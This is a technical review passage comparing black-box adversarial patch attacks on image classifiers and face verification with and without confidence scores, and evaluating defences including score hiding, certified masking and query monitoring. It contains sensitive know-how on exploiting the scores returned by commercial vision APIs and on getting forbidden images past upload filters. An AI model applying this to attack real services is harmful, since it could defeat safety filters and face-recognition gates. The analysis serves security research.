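The two LOAP rows suggest that a targeted attacker loses 76 percentage points without gradients. With Patch-RS, which was designed to use scores, the loss is 39 points. Running an attack with less access than it was designed for can therefore make the missing information look about twice as valuable as it is. The same problem arises when researchers withhold scores.

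TPA is the textured version of PatchAttack. Yang and colleagues prepared 30 texture pictures for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, using the training images and a public classifier. A reinforcement-learning agent chooses a texture, which piece of it to use and where to paste it. If one patch isn't enough, a new agent adds another. With up to eight square patches, each covering 2% of the image, TPA cut ResNet50's accuracy to 0.3%, covering 3.10% of the image on average and using 983 queries. Its targeted attacks, with up to ten patches, nearly always succeeded.

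TPA's 6.0% in the table above comes from limiting it to one square covering 3.2% of the image. The area limit matters at least as much as the choice of method here.

MPA is the version with three plain rectangles. Its reward penalizes area, so the agent learns to use small rectangles. MPA's untargeted attacks always succeeded but used nearly the whole budget of 10,000 queries.

A more recent score-based attack, PatchBandit, targets object detectors. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* counts a success only if the confidence of the detector's top class falls by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less, which a label-only attacker couldn't check. On Faster R-CNN, PatchBandit succeeded on 89.7% of images with a median patch area of 0.92% and 177 queries.

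For another detector, YOLOv5, the paper's text gives a median of 49 queries, but its results table gives 1,079. The lower figure probably counts rounds of the search, each with 22 queries, because 1 + 49 × 22 = 1,079 and most of the table's other entries for this detector also equal one plus a multiple of 22. PatchBandit therefore probably needs about as many queries as DevoPatch, although the two attack different kinds of model.

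### The same attacks with only labels

Chen and colleagues compared DevoPatch with five score-based attacks, all of which they gave only labels. To run these attacks they had to turn each label into something like a set of scores. They used label smoothing, a technique from the training of classifiers. With K classes and a setting ε, its standard form gives

- the predicted class a score of 1 − ε + ε/K
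- every other class a score of ε/K

Chen and colleagues set ε to 0.1. With 1,000 classes, the predicted class gets a score of 0.9001 and each of the others gets 0.0001, regardless of the model's confidence.

They credit the idea to Ilyas and colleagues but leave out the averaging over noisy copies that let the substitute score rise gradually. Label smoothing takes no extra queries, but it adds no information.

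These are the success rates on 1,000 ImageNet images, with at most 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 50,000 for a targeted one. HPA is Fawzi and Frossard's method of randomly sampling plain rectangles, and Adv-watermark pastes a ready-made logo.

| Attack, with labels only | Untargeted: ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Mixer-B | Targeted: ResNet-152 | ViT-B | Mixer-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
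| HPA | 98.8% | 98.1% | 87.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| MPA | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.5% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.2% |
| TPA | 84.8% | 82.3% | 96.1% | 82.0% | 71.8% | 91.0% |
| Adv-watermark | 44.7% | 30.6% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| Patch-RS | 55.4% | 42.1% | 63.5% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| DevoPatch | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Patch-RS's success rate drops the most when scores are withheld. Its targeted attacks on ResNet-152 succeeded only 0.1% of the time, even with patches covering 24.12% of the image. Croce and colleagues reported 55.6% on a different ResNet, with patches limited to less than a seventh of that area. The difference between the two ResNets can't explain so large a drop.

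Patch-RS probably does badly without scores because of its rule for keeping changes. With smoothed labels, the untargeted loss is 0.9 for every patch that leaves the label at "banana". Patch-RS keeps a change only if the loss falls, so it discards every change until one flips the label. It then uses thousands of queries to test small alterations to the same random patch, without building on any of them. An attacker who drew a new patch and position each time would probably do better.

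MPA copes well in untargeted attacks because part of its reward doesn't depend on the model. The reward is

ln(1 − score of the true class) − area/σ²

where σ sets the strength of the penalty. With smoothed labels, the first term is −2.30 while the model is right and almost zero once it is wrong. The second term still tells the agent which of two successful patches is smaller. DevoPatch's fitness rule works in much the same way. In a targeted attack, plain rectangles hardly ever produce the target class, so the area penalty has nothing useful to compare.

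TPA is the only one of the five that starts with material from the target class and still works in targeted attacks. Its agent gets a reward of −9.21 for every failure and −0.11 for every success, so it learns nothing until a patch happens to work. A large square of target-class texture works often enough for the agent to start learning.

Chen and colleagues may also have run TPA with a stopping rule that puts it at a disadvantage. In Yang and colleagues' version, the search stops when the reward barely changes over three rounds. With scores, this means the agent has finished learning, but with only labels it could happen in the first three rounds because every patch has failed. Chen and colleagues don't say whether they switched the rule off.

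### A comparison with the same target faces

To remove one unfair advantage from the face-verification tests, Chen and colleagues gave TPA the same target faces as DevoPatch. TPA normally uses its prepared textures, while DevoPatch uses photographs. In the impersonation attack, the attacker has to make the system accept photographs of two different people as a match. Each row of results covers 400 pairs from the LFW or CelebA photo collections, and DevoPatch succeeded on every pair.

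| System and photographs | TPA success | TPA area | TPA queries | DevoPatch area | DevoPatch queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, LFW | 52.5% | 12.76% | 27,353 | 12.28% | 960 |
| CosFace, LFW | 56.6% | 12.05% | 25,828 | 11.40% | 1,025 |
| FaceNet, LFW | 76.0% | 12.69% | 16,028 | 12.38% | 1,035 |
| ArcFace, CelebA | 58.5% | 7.66% | 25,030 | 7.48% | 993 |
| CosFace, CelebA | 67.0% | 4.92% | 20,178 | 4.63% | 1,080 |
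| FaceNet, CelebA | 71.5% | 7.22% | 19,640 | 7.17% | 1,058 |

TPA used about 15 to 28 times as many queries as DevoPatch and failed on a quarter to a half of the pairs. This comparison is better evidence than the ImageNet test that DevoPatch's search is well suited to label-only attacks, because both attacks could copy from the same faces. It doesn't show how much scores would help, since neither attack had access to them.

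Impersonation is also easier than a targeted attack on ImageNet, because the model has only two possible answers. On CosFace with CelebA photographs, MPA's plain rectangles made 59.5% of the pairs match, not far below the 67.0% that TPA achieved with pieces of the target's face. Many of these pairs must already have been close to matching.

### Fixed squares against free rectangles

DevoPatch's perfect success rate follows from its design. DevoPatch also has an advantage in these tables because it could use as much area as each image required, while TPA, Patch-RS and Adv-watermark had to use a patch of fixed size.

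Chen and colleagues seem to have based the fixed patch size for TPA and Patch-RS on DevoPatch's average. On ResNet-152, DevoPatch's targeted patches covered 23.78% of the image on average. The TPA and Patch-RS patches covered 24.12%, which is the area of a square 110 pixels wide, the smallest whole-pixel square above that average. The other ImageNet sizes follow the same pattern, and the face sizes are also close to DevoPatch's averages.

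The areas are not equivalent, because DevoPatch's is an average over images and TPA's is the same for every image. If one image needs a patch of 10% and another needs 38%, DevoPatch succeeds on both with an average of 24%. TPA uses 24% on both and probably fails on the second. To compare the attacks fairly, Chen and colleagues would have to count every DevoPatch result above 24.12% as a failure.

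The DevoPatch paper doesn't report how many of its patches fit within the size limit. The earlier estimate from repeated draws of the target photograph suggests that patch sizes vary widely, so perhaps only half to two thirds would fit. TPA's success rate under that limit was 82.0%, so it may be the stronger attack at that size, even without scores, though it uses more queries. On faces, counting only patches within the limit could remove most of the gap between DevoPatch's 100% and TPA's 52.5% to 76.0%.

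MPA and HPA could adjust patch size, so their results are easier to compare with DevoPatch's. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-152, MPA's patches covered 14.10% of the image, against 10.00% for DevoPatch. Most of DevoPatch's size advantage seems to come from the pasted photograph, since its patches cover 13.5% to 15.3% of the image when they are plain colours. Its search still uses fewer queries than MPA's, which always used about 10,000.

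### How failed attacks inflate the query counts

The average query counts for TPA and Patch-RS include failed attacks, which apparently count as using the entire budget. The clearest example is Patch-RS's targeted attack on ResNet-152, which averaged 49,950.3 queries with a success rate of 0.1%. If 999 of 1,000 attacks failed after 50,000 queries each, the one success took about 300.

The same calculation narrows the gap between TPA and DevoPatch. On ResNet-152, TPA failed on 18% of images, and these failures account for 9,000 of the 12,614 queries it averaged per image. The remaining 3,614 come from successful attacks, which therefore took about 4,400 queries each. This reduces the ratio to DevoPatch's figure from ten to 3.5. On faces, the ratio falls from between 15 and 28 to between five and seven. If TPA stopped some failed attacks before they used the full budget, its successful attacks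 took more queries than these estimates.

Even then, the counts measure different things. TPA's count stops when the attack first succeeds, while DevoPatch's continues long after the first success, until the attack finds its smallest patch.

Croce and colleagues also include failures in the average, explaining that this makes attacks with different success rates easier to compare. This is reasonable if the success rate is reported with the average. But a large average then partly reflects a low success rate, so the two shouldn't count as separate weaknesses.

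### Universal patches without scores

Tao and colleagues ran a similar comparison for universal patches. They gave three score-based attacks only labels, with the same patch size and query budget as HardBeat. Bandits and SPSA estimate a direction by adding noise to the patch and measuring how the output changes, and Bandits also reuses information from earlier steps and neighbouring pixels. The table shows how many of the 90 class pairs exceeded each success rate on a ResNet18:

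| Attack, with labels only | CIFAR-10: above 90% | CIFAR-10: above 50% | House numbers: above 90% | House numbers: above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardBeat | 7 | 25 | 4 | 34 |
| Sparse-RS | 3 | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| SPSA | 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Bandits | 0 | 3 | 0 | 2 |

The score-based attacks do badly without scores, but they don't collapse as Patch-RS did on single images. They still get a graded signal from the share of images whose predicted label changes. On CIFAR-10, Sparse-RS even exceeded 50% for slightly more pairs than HopSkipJump, which was designed for labels.

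Sparse-RS also had far fewer queries in Tao and colleagues' test than in its own universal test. In the original test, Croce and colleagues pasted each draft patch into 30 training images, kept a change if the total loss fell, and replaced the images every 10,000 steps. They report a limit of 100,000 queries, but each of the 100,000 steps queries all 30 images, so the total is 3 million. Tao and colleagues allowed 50,000 queries, enough to test only 500 draft patches on 100 images each. Some of Sparse-RS's poor result may therefore come from the lower query limit rather than the lack of scores.

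Patch-RS used scores and 3 million queries to make universal patches of 50 × 50 pixels for ten ImageNet classes. On average, the classifier VGG predicted the target class on 70.8% of new images with these patches, and ResNet-50 did so on 30.4%. The patches had to work on images of any class and at random positions. HardBeat's patches only have to make images of one class be classified as one other class, and they always go in the same place, but HardBeat has a sixtieth of the queries. Because the tasks and query limits differ, we can't tell from these results how much withholding scores weakens an attack.

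### Closer comparisons from video and scattered pixels

A fair test would run the same attack twice on the same images, once with scores and once with only labels, and count successes at several patch sizes and query limits. The attack would also need a sensible way to use labels, such as starting from a piece of an image of the target class. None of the four papers on image-classifier patches discussed here includes such a test.

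Tang and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on video with scores, and Jiang and colleagues ran it with only labels, which comes close to a direct comparison. The attack's success rate dropped sharply without scores, but this exaggerates the loss because the attack had no target-class clip to start from.

Attacks on scattered pixels give a better idea of what is lost, because good ones exist both with and without scores. Croce and colleagues used the pixel version of Sparse-RS, which uses scores, to change at most 150 pixels of an ImageNet image, or about 0.3%. About 80% of its targeted attacks on ResNet-50 succeeded within 20,000 queries. RLGPA, the label-only attack that restores groups of colour values, changed a median of 0.34% of the values after the same number of queries, so fewer than half of its attacks would have succeeded within a limit of 0.3%.

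At about the same size and number of queries, withholding scores reduced targeted success from roughly 80% to somewhat below 50%. The comparison slightly favours RLGPA, which could change individual colour values, while Sparse-RS had to change whole pixels. The exact gap is uncertain because the images, and perhaps the trained models, differed.

The gap is far wider at a much stricter limit of 0.1% of colour values. Sparse-RS succeeded in 80.0% of targeted attacks with scores, compared with 3.5% for RLGPA with labels. Part of the gap comes from the query limits, which were 100,000 for Sparse-RS and 20,000 for RLGPA.

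The difference is smaller in untargeted attacks. Sparse-RS, which uses scores, fooled ResNet-50 on 94.6% of images by changing at most 50 pixels, with an average of 1,176 queries. SparseEvo, which uses only labels, needed to change a median of about 40 pixels after 2,000 queries, so it would have succeeded on at least half of the images within the 50-pixel limit.

### What each kind of attack loses

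In the table of patch results, rows with the same letter come from the same test and use the same rule for patch size, so their success rates can be compared. No letter includes both score-based and label-only attacks, so the table has no matched comparison between the two. The single-image attacks were all tested on ImageNet ResNets, with ResNet-50 for the score-based attacks and ResNet-152 for the label-only ones.

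| Group | Attack | Access | Patch area | Success | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Untargeted** | | | | | |
| A | TPA, up to eight 2% squares | Scores | 3.10% | 99.6% | 983 |
| A | MPA, coloured rectangles | Scores | 5.41% | 100% | 9,681 |
| B | Patch-RS | Scores | 0.80% | 79.5% | 2,808 |
| C | Patch-RS | Labels | 10.05% | 55.4% | 4,754 |
| C | TPA, one square | Labels | 10.05% | 84.8% | 2,768 |
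| D | MPA | Labels | 14.10% | 99.5% | 10,000 |
| D | DevoPatch | Labels | 10.00% | 100% | 1,350 |
| **Targeted** | | | | | |
| E | TPA, up to ten 2% squares | Scores | 7.80% | 97.6% | 15,728 |
| E | TPA, up to ten 10% squares | Scores | 15.36% | 100% | 3,747 |
| F | Patch-RS | Scores | 3.19% | 55.6% | 30,290 |
| G | Patch-RS | Labels | 24.12% | 0.1% | 49,950 |
| G | TPA, one square | Labels | 24.12% | 82.0% | 12,614 |
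| H | MPA | Labels | 35.87% | 1.8% | 50,000 |
| H | DevoPatch | Labels | 23.78% | 100% | 1,262 |
| **Universal** | | | | | |
| I | Patch-RS, images of any class, ResNet-50 | Scores | 4.98% | 30.4% | 3 million |
| J | HardBeat, one class to another, CIFAR-10 | Labels | 4.79% | Above 50% for 25 of 90 pairs | 50,000 |
| J | Sparse-RS, one class to another, CIFAR-10 | Labels | 4.79% | Above 50% for 9 of 90 pairs | 50,000 |

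**Untargeted attacks** mainly need larger patches when scores are withheld. MPA offers the most useful comparison because it could choose its patch size in both settings and succeeded almost every time. Its patches covered 5.41% of the image with scores, or 6.57% when limited to grey, and 14.10% with labels alone. The ratio is similar for the best attacks, TPA with scores (3.10%) and DevoPatch with labels (10.00%), which used roughly the same number of queries. An attacker without scores should therefore expect to need a patch two to three times as large. This ratio may be slightly too high, because Yang and colleagues included images that ResNet-50 already misclassified, which may have lowered their averages. Withholding scores matters more when the attacker has room for only a very small patch. With scores, Patch-RS fooled ResNet-50 on four images in five using 0.8% of the picture, while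 DevoPatch's average patch is over twelve times that size.

Targeted attacks lose more, and the loss grows with the number of queries. After about 4,000 queries, patches from TPA, which uses scores, covered 15% of the image, while those from DevoPatch, which uses only labels, covered 22%. After 7,000 to 9,000 queries, they covered 10% and 21%. TPA reached 7.80% after about 16,000 queries, while DevoPatch had nearly stopped improving at 21%. Some of this gap comes from TPA's prepared textures and its freedom to use up to ten squares. But scattered-pixel attacks, which aren't confined to one rectangle, also do clearly worse without scores. Patch-RS and MPA show that a targeted attacker with only labels and no target-class material has almost no chance on ImageNet.

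There is no usable estimate of the loss for **universal attacks**. It is probably smaller than the collapse of Patch-RS on single images, because the number of images whose labels flip partly replaces the missing scores. But HardBeat found no signal for some class pairs, and scores might have shown which changes were helping there. Rerunning HardBeat's 90 CIFAR-10 pairs with a good score-based attack, at the same patch size and budget, would measure the loss directly for the first time.

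## What hiding scores and other defences achieve

Hiding the scores is the simplest defence against an attacker who relies on them, and the owner can do it without retraining the model. The main commercial image services don't hide them. Other defences try to neutralise the patch in each image or look for signs of an attack in the stream of queries.

### What image services return

Google's Cloud Vision returns a score from 0 to 1 with each label, according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*. Amazon's Rekognition returns a percentage. In an example from AWS's *DetectLabels*, a picture of a lighthouse, a rock and the sea gets 98.4629 for "lighthouse" and 79.2097 for "rock". According to AWS, classifiers that customers train on Amazon's service also return a confidence with each label. Azure gives more digits, such as 0.894050121307373 for "lawn" in Microsoft's *Image tagging (version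 4.0)*, and Clarifai gives values such as 0.9321725 for "tramway".

By default, Rekognition leaves out labels with less than 55% confidence, which would hide the score for "toaster" while the model still classifies the image as a banana. But the caller can lower this threshold to zero and request up to 1,000 labels. An attacker could therefore probably watch the score for "toaster" rise from a low starting point.

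Cloud Vision gives less detail in its filter for adult or violent content, which returns one of five levels, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", instead of a number. Google Cloud says this keeps results stable when the model changes, and doesn't mention attacks. An attacker trying to get a forbidden picture past the filter can still see when it moves from one level to the next, and so has more information than an attacker who sees only the predicted label.

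Finished products more often give label-only access. For example, a face-recognition gate opens or stays shut, and a website accepts or refuses an upload. Feng and colleagues point out that a deployed model has to reveal its final decision to be useful, even if its maker keeps everything else secret. A product can also hide scores that it gets from a commercial service, since only the product's developer sees the service's full reply.

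The published attacks haven't really been tested on systems that hide their scores. OpenALPR, the licence-plate reader that GRAPHITE attacked, returns a confidence score, but Feng and colleagues discarded it. HardBeat likewise ignored any scores that Azure and Clarifai returned.

What attackers see on Azure will change when Microsoft shuts down its image-analysis service on 25 September 2028. Support for custom classifiers ends the same day, according to Microsoft's *What is Custom Vision?*. The replacements for image analysis include generative models, which can answer in sentences. If they do, an attacker would have the kind of access that HardPatch uses.

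### Blurring or altering the scores

A service that has to return scores can make them less useful to an attacker by rounding them, adding random noise, or shifting them to steer the attacker's search in the wrong direction. Suppose a change to a patch raises the score for "toaster" from 0.051 to 0.054. If the service rounds to two decimal places, the attacker sees 0.05 both times and can't tell that the change helped.

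These defences normally leave the top label unchanged because honest customers need it. DevoPatch uses only that label, so it would send the same queries and produce the same patch whether the service returned exact scores, rounded scores or none.

Altering scores can therefore, at most, force an attacker to use a label-only method. On ImageNet, that seems to mean an untargeted patch must be two to three times as large. The extra size matters if the attacker has room for only a small sticker, but not much if they can cover a tenth of the picture.

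A service could go further and sometimes return the wrong label for images close to the border between two classes. This might make DevoPatch discard a good window or keep one that doesn't work. The effect on GRAPHITE would probably be smaller, since it already averages the labels of 100 views. But honest customers with borderline images would also get wrong answers.

### Removing regions that look like noise

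Patches made with gradients often look like dense, colourful noise. *IPG* (2025), a paper on training models to resist patches, describes two common assumptions about them: they add fine detail to one part of the image, and they usually don't overlap the main object. Two older defences look for regions of this kind and clean them up before the classifier sees the image:

- **Digital watermarking** borrows from methods for removing watermarks from photographs. It uses a saliency map, which marks the pixels that most influence the model's answer, to find a small suspicious region and then paints over it.
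- **Local gradient smoothing** measures how sharply the colours change between neighbouring pixels and weakens areas where sharp changes are concentrated. The "gradient" in its name refers to these changes in the picture, so the method doesn't need the model's gradients.

Chen and colleagues ran DevoPatch against both, and against two certified defences. The second column shows how many unattacked images each defended model got wrong:

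| Defence and model | Errors without attack | Untargeted area | Untargeted queries | Targeted area | Targeted queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ResNet-152 | 0% | 10.00% | 1,350 | 23.78% | 1,262 |
| Digital watermarking, ResNet-152 | 0.4% | 10.00% | 1,347 | 23.78% | 1,263 |
| Local gradient smoothing, ResNet-152 | 3.1% | 9.87% | 1,384 | 23.63% | 1,281 |
| Derandomized smoothing, ResNet-50 | 10.0% | 9.80% | 1,159 | 22.72% | 1,232 |
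| ECViT, ECViT-B | 2.9% | 17.43% | 1,181 | 26.11% | 1,139 |

DevoPatch succeeded every time, which its design almost guarantees, so a defence is better judged by whether it forced the attack to use a larger patch. Neither of the two cleaning methods did. The average patch area was the same to two decimal places with and without digital watermarking, so this defence seems to have changed almost none of the model's predictions.

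Chen and colleagues suggest that the defences missed the patches because the patches are pieces of natural photographs. A piece of a toaster photograph has the same mixture of edges and smooth surfaces as the rest of the picture. A defence that removed such a piece would probably also remove real toasters from ordinary photographs.

That explanation is plausible, but size alone might explain the failure, since digital watermarking targets small patches and DevoPatch's are large. For another experiment, Chen and colleagues had already filled DevoPatch's rectangles with colours optimised by gradients. Running those patches through the same defences would have separated the effect of natural texture from that of size.

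### Voting on narrow strips

A certified defence comes with a proof that, for some images, no patch up to a stated size can change the model's answer. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends such guarantees to models that name several objects at once, notes that they cover every possible attack within the stated limits, including attacks not yet invented. The guarantees therefore hold whether the attacker has gradients, scores or only labels.

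Derandomized smoothing gets its guarantee from a vote. The model classifies the image many times, each time seeing only a narrow vertical strip, and the class with the most votes wins. A patch can influence only the strips that it touches:

number of strips touched = patch width + strip width − 1

Each strip the patch touches could switch its vote from the correct class to a rival, reducing the correct class's lead over that rival by two. The patch therefore cannot change the prediction if the correct class leads by more than twice the number of strips touched.

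Suppose the image is 224 pixels wide, each strip is 25 pixels wide, and there is one strip for each starting column, with strips at the right edge continuing on the left. The total is 224 votes:

| Square patch | Share of the image | Strips touched | Lead needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 pixels | 2% | 56 | More than 112 |
| 71 × 71 pixels | 10% | 95 | More than 190 |
| 109 × 109 pixels | 24% | 133 | More than 266, which is impossible |

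The 10% and 24% squares match the average areas of DevoPatch's untargeted and targeted patches on ResNet-152. With these settings, the defence could almost never guarantee the answer against a 10% square and never against a 24% one.

The patch's shape also matters. A patch 224 pixels wide and 5 high covers about as much of the picture as the 32 × 32 square, but it touches every vertical strip. DevoPatch can choose such shapes, so a guarantee for a 2% square doesn't extend to every rectangle of the same area.

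ECViT uses a vision transformer for the same kind of vote. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that its guarantee doesn't hold for rectangles larger than 10% of the image, and DevoPatch's average patch was well above that. DevoPatch's successes don't contradict the proof, because even on an image where the guarantee held, a patch larger than the guaranteed size could still succeed.

ECViT made untargeted attacks harder. The average patch used against it was 26% larger than the one used against the undefended ViT-B, probably the closest comparison. In targeted attacks, the average patch size rose only from 25.99% to 26.11%. Chen and colleagues don't report results for an undefended ResNet-50, so the effect of derandomized smoothing is unclear.

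### PatchGuard and scattered changes

PatchGuard limits the patch's influence by using a network in which each internal feature depends on only a small part of the image. A compact patch then affects only a few features and can change the prediction only by making their values abnormally large. PatchGuard looks for these large values and masks them.

GRAPHITE's changes don't have to be compact. Feng and colleagues attacked a PatchGuard model on 50 random pairs of images from CIFAR-10. On average, the model gave the attacked images the target label in 72.5% of simulated views, and each attack changed about 169 of the 1,024 pixels (16.5%) and took 153,400 queries. In 17 cases the changes covered less than 10% of the image, and in one case changing ten pixels was enough to make the model label a dog as a cat.

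Feng and colleagues used milder changes of view than for traffic signs, with rotations of at most 10 degrees and no changes of lighting, because the model had trouble recognising even CIFAR-10 pictures without a patch under stronger changes. They don't report the same attack on an undefended model, so the test doesn't show how much extra area or how many extra queries the attacker needed because of PatchGuard.

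PatchGuard mainly tests patches in a single part of the image. Changes spread over the image can affect many features without making any of them unusually large. GRAPHITE's attack didn't fit the assumption of one compact region, so PatchGuard's guarantee didn't cover it.

### Covering the patch with masks

PatchGuard and other defences that rely on small parts of the image lose a lot of ordinary accuracy. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, put the best earlier result on ImageNet at around 55%, compared with 80% to 90% for the best undefended models. PatchCleanser works with any classifier, because it only covers parts of the input. It needs a set of masks large enough and close enough together that at least one of them hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. Then it proceeds as follows:

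1. Apply each mask to the image separately and record the model's answers.
2. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
3. If they disagree, take each answer that differs from the majority. Keep the mask that produced it and add every mask in the set as a second one. If all these two-mask answers match the one under examination, return it.
4. If no minority answer passes this test, return the majority answer.

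Suppose a patch on a photograph of a banana makes the model predict "toaster". Most of PatchCleanser's single masks miss the patch, so the majority prediction is "toaster". One mask covers the patch, and the model predicts "banana". Adding a second mask to that image can't uncover the patch, so the model still predicts "banana", and PatchCleanser returns the correct label.

PatchCleanser guarantees that no patch that fits under one mask can change its answer, provided the model predicts "banana" for the original photograph under every possible pair of masks. A mask that covers the patch then gives "banana", both alone and paired with any other mask. A wrong minority answer fails the third step because one of the second masks covers the patch and restores "banana". If "banana" is the majority answer, all the wrong answers fail and PatchCleanser returns "banana" by default.

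On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of unattacked images correctly and guaranteed a correct answer for 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. DevoPatch's untargeted patches are about five times that size on average. To cover a targeted patch that takes up 24% of the image, each mask would have to hide at least that much, so a pair of masks could hide almost half the image, and few photographs would keep their label under every pair.

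A 2% guarantee covers many of the small patches that attackers can make with scores, but most patches that DevoPatch makes without scores are probably too large for it. The owner would have to rely on people noticing these larger patches.

### What HardBeat's result against PatchCleanser means

Tao and colleagues tested PatchCleanser on HardBeat's patches, which cover 4.79% of the image. They report that PatchCleanser could guarantee the answer for only 0.17% of CIFAR-10 images and none of the house-number digits. They explain that masks large enough to cover the patch also hide too much of these small images.

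The test was unusual because Tao and colleagues ran the check on images that already contained the patch, whereas Xiang and colleagues run it on clean images. On a patched image, most pairs of masks don't cover the patch, so a patch that works will usually make the check fail, even if PatchCleanser would recover the correct answer.

Successful patches can't explain the whole result, though, because many of HardBeat's CIFAR-10 patches hardly fooled the classifier. The result was near zero even with these weak patches, which suggests that the masks themselves often changed the label, as Tao and colleagues say.

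The accuracy of PatchCleanser's final answers is a better measure of how well it withstands the attack. Tao and colleagues say that this accuracy was no better than the undefended model's in most cases, but they leave the details to a supplement.

The two measures can differ widely on traffic signs, whose meaning often depends on a small symbol in the middle that one mask can hide. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026), the original PatchCleanser could guarantee the answer for only 1.7% to 4.8% of images, depending on the classifier, but it answered correctly on 72.8% to 74.6% of images with real adversarial patches.

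The study then trained the classifiers on signs covered by random pairs of PatchCleanser's masks, with more masks near the centre. This raised the guaranteed share to between 53.5% and 60.0%, and the accuracy on patched images to between 80.9% and 85.7%. If Tao and colleagues used classifiers that had not been trained on masked images, similar training might have improved their results too.

### Newer guarantees

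There seem to be no published tests of the newest certified defences against DevoPatch, GRAPHITE or HardBeat. Such tests matter less for certified defences than for other kinds, because the proof already covers label-only patches of the permitted size and shape. Tests would still show how well these defences handle larger or scattered patches.

*CertMask* (2025) is about choosing masks that cover the image as efficiently as possible. PatchDEMUX guarantees a minimum number of correct labels for an image that contains several objects. This suits the collage problem because the model can return both "banana" and "toaster" instead of only one of them.

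Most guarantees also apply only to a test set, because the check needs the correct label, which the owner doesn't have for a new image from a user. Xiang and colleagues say they don't aim to guarantee individual images in real use. *MRCert* (2026) aims to certify images after deployment, including those that already carry a patch.

### Moving the suspicious region to other images

SentiNet tries to detect universal patches. It cuts out the region most responsible for the model's label and pastes it onto a set of clean images. If many of those images switch to the same label, the region is probably a universal patch. This assumes that the patch keeps its effect on other images.

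Tao and colleagues tested SentiNet on CIFAR-10 HardBeat patches that worked on more than 60% of images, and its detection accuracy averaged 50.53%. SentiNet's developers had reported that it detected 98.5% of attacks that used Brown and colleagues' gradient-based patches. Tao and colleagues suggest that HardBeat's patches are less strongly associated with the target class because the attack has no access to the model's internals.

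A simpler explanation may be that a HardBeat patch made to turn frogs into birds has little effect when SentiNet pastes it onto pictures of ships and horses. Brown and colleagues made their patches to work in any scene, so SentiNet's test is much better suited to detecting them.

DevoPatch would challenge SentiNet differently because it fits each patch to a single image. Some of its fragments would probably have little effect on other images. Others might transfer because they show a recognisable toaster, but a toaster cut from an ordinary photograph would transfer too, and SentiNet would have trouble telling the two apart.

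### Watching the queries

The defences so far examine one image at a time, but a service can also detect attacks by comparing the images it receives, because most attacks send long series of similar pictures. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes an early version of this defence that converts each query into a compact code and looks for similar codes from the same account. Blacklight, a later system, slides a small window over each image and computes a short fingerprint, called a hash, at each position. It flags a query whose hashes match those of an earlier query.

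The same paper describes a method that uses the service's internal scores, which the owner can see even if the attacker can't. A query is near the border between two classes when the model's two highest scores are almost equal, such as 0.41 for "banana" and 0.40 for "toaster". An account that sends many such queries is suspicious. This might work against DevoPatch, whose smallest successful windows are probably close to the border.

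DevoPatch also looks easy for Blacklight to detect. Late in the search, two successive queries show the same banana photograph with the edges of the window moved by a pixel or two. Chen and colleagues argue that using few queries helps an attacker get past such defences, but they didn't test this, and more than a thousand nearly identical pictures should still stand out.

The results for other label-only attacks are mixed. In Liu and colleagues' tests of whole-image attacks, Blacklight detected one competing method 95% of the time and the others every time, but it failed to stop a modified version of their own attack. It also failed against HardBeat. On Clarifai's hosted digit classifier, it flagged only 0.2% of the queries, and the patches still worked on 70% of images on average. It flagged nothing in seven of the ten attacks, and in the other three the first flag came after 160 of the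 240 queries.

Monitoring can also flag honest users. A security camera sends many nearly identical pictures in a row, which both Blacklight and the account-based method could misclassify as an attack. A stricter threshold catches more attackers but also blocks more of these cameras.

The service also needs a record of earlier queries. Azure's custom classifiers normally keep submitted images so the owner can use them for training, as Microsoft explains, but the caller can choose a method that doesn't store them. An owner who relied on the stored images to spot attacks could miss some queries.

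### Queries that are suspicious in themselves

A single query can also give an attacker away. If someone is trying to get a forbidden picture past a website's upload filter, each draft patch that fails leaves the picture classified as forbidden, and the website may suspend the account. A draft that gets through attracts no attention. The two results are about equally useful to the search, but a failure is much riskier for the attacker.

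Query counts usually combine successful and failed queries. About half of the Boundary Attack's sideways steps fail by design, so against a filter that suspends accounts, a thousand of them would mean about 500 forbidden uploads. DevoPatch's average query count doesn't show how many queries failed, so it isn't enough to estimate how hard it would be to attack such a filter. Researchers would need to report failed queries separately.
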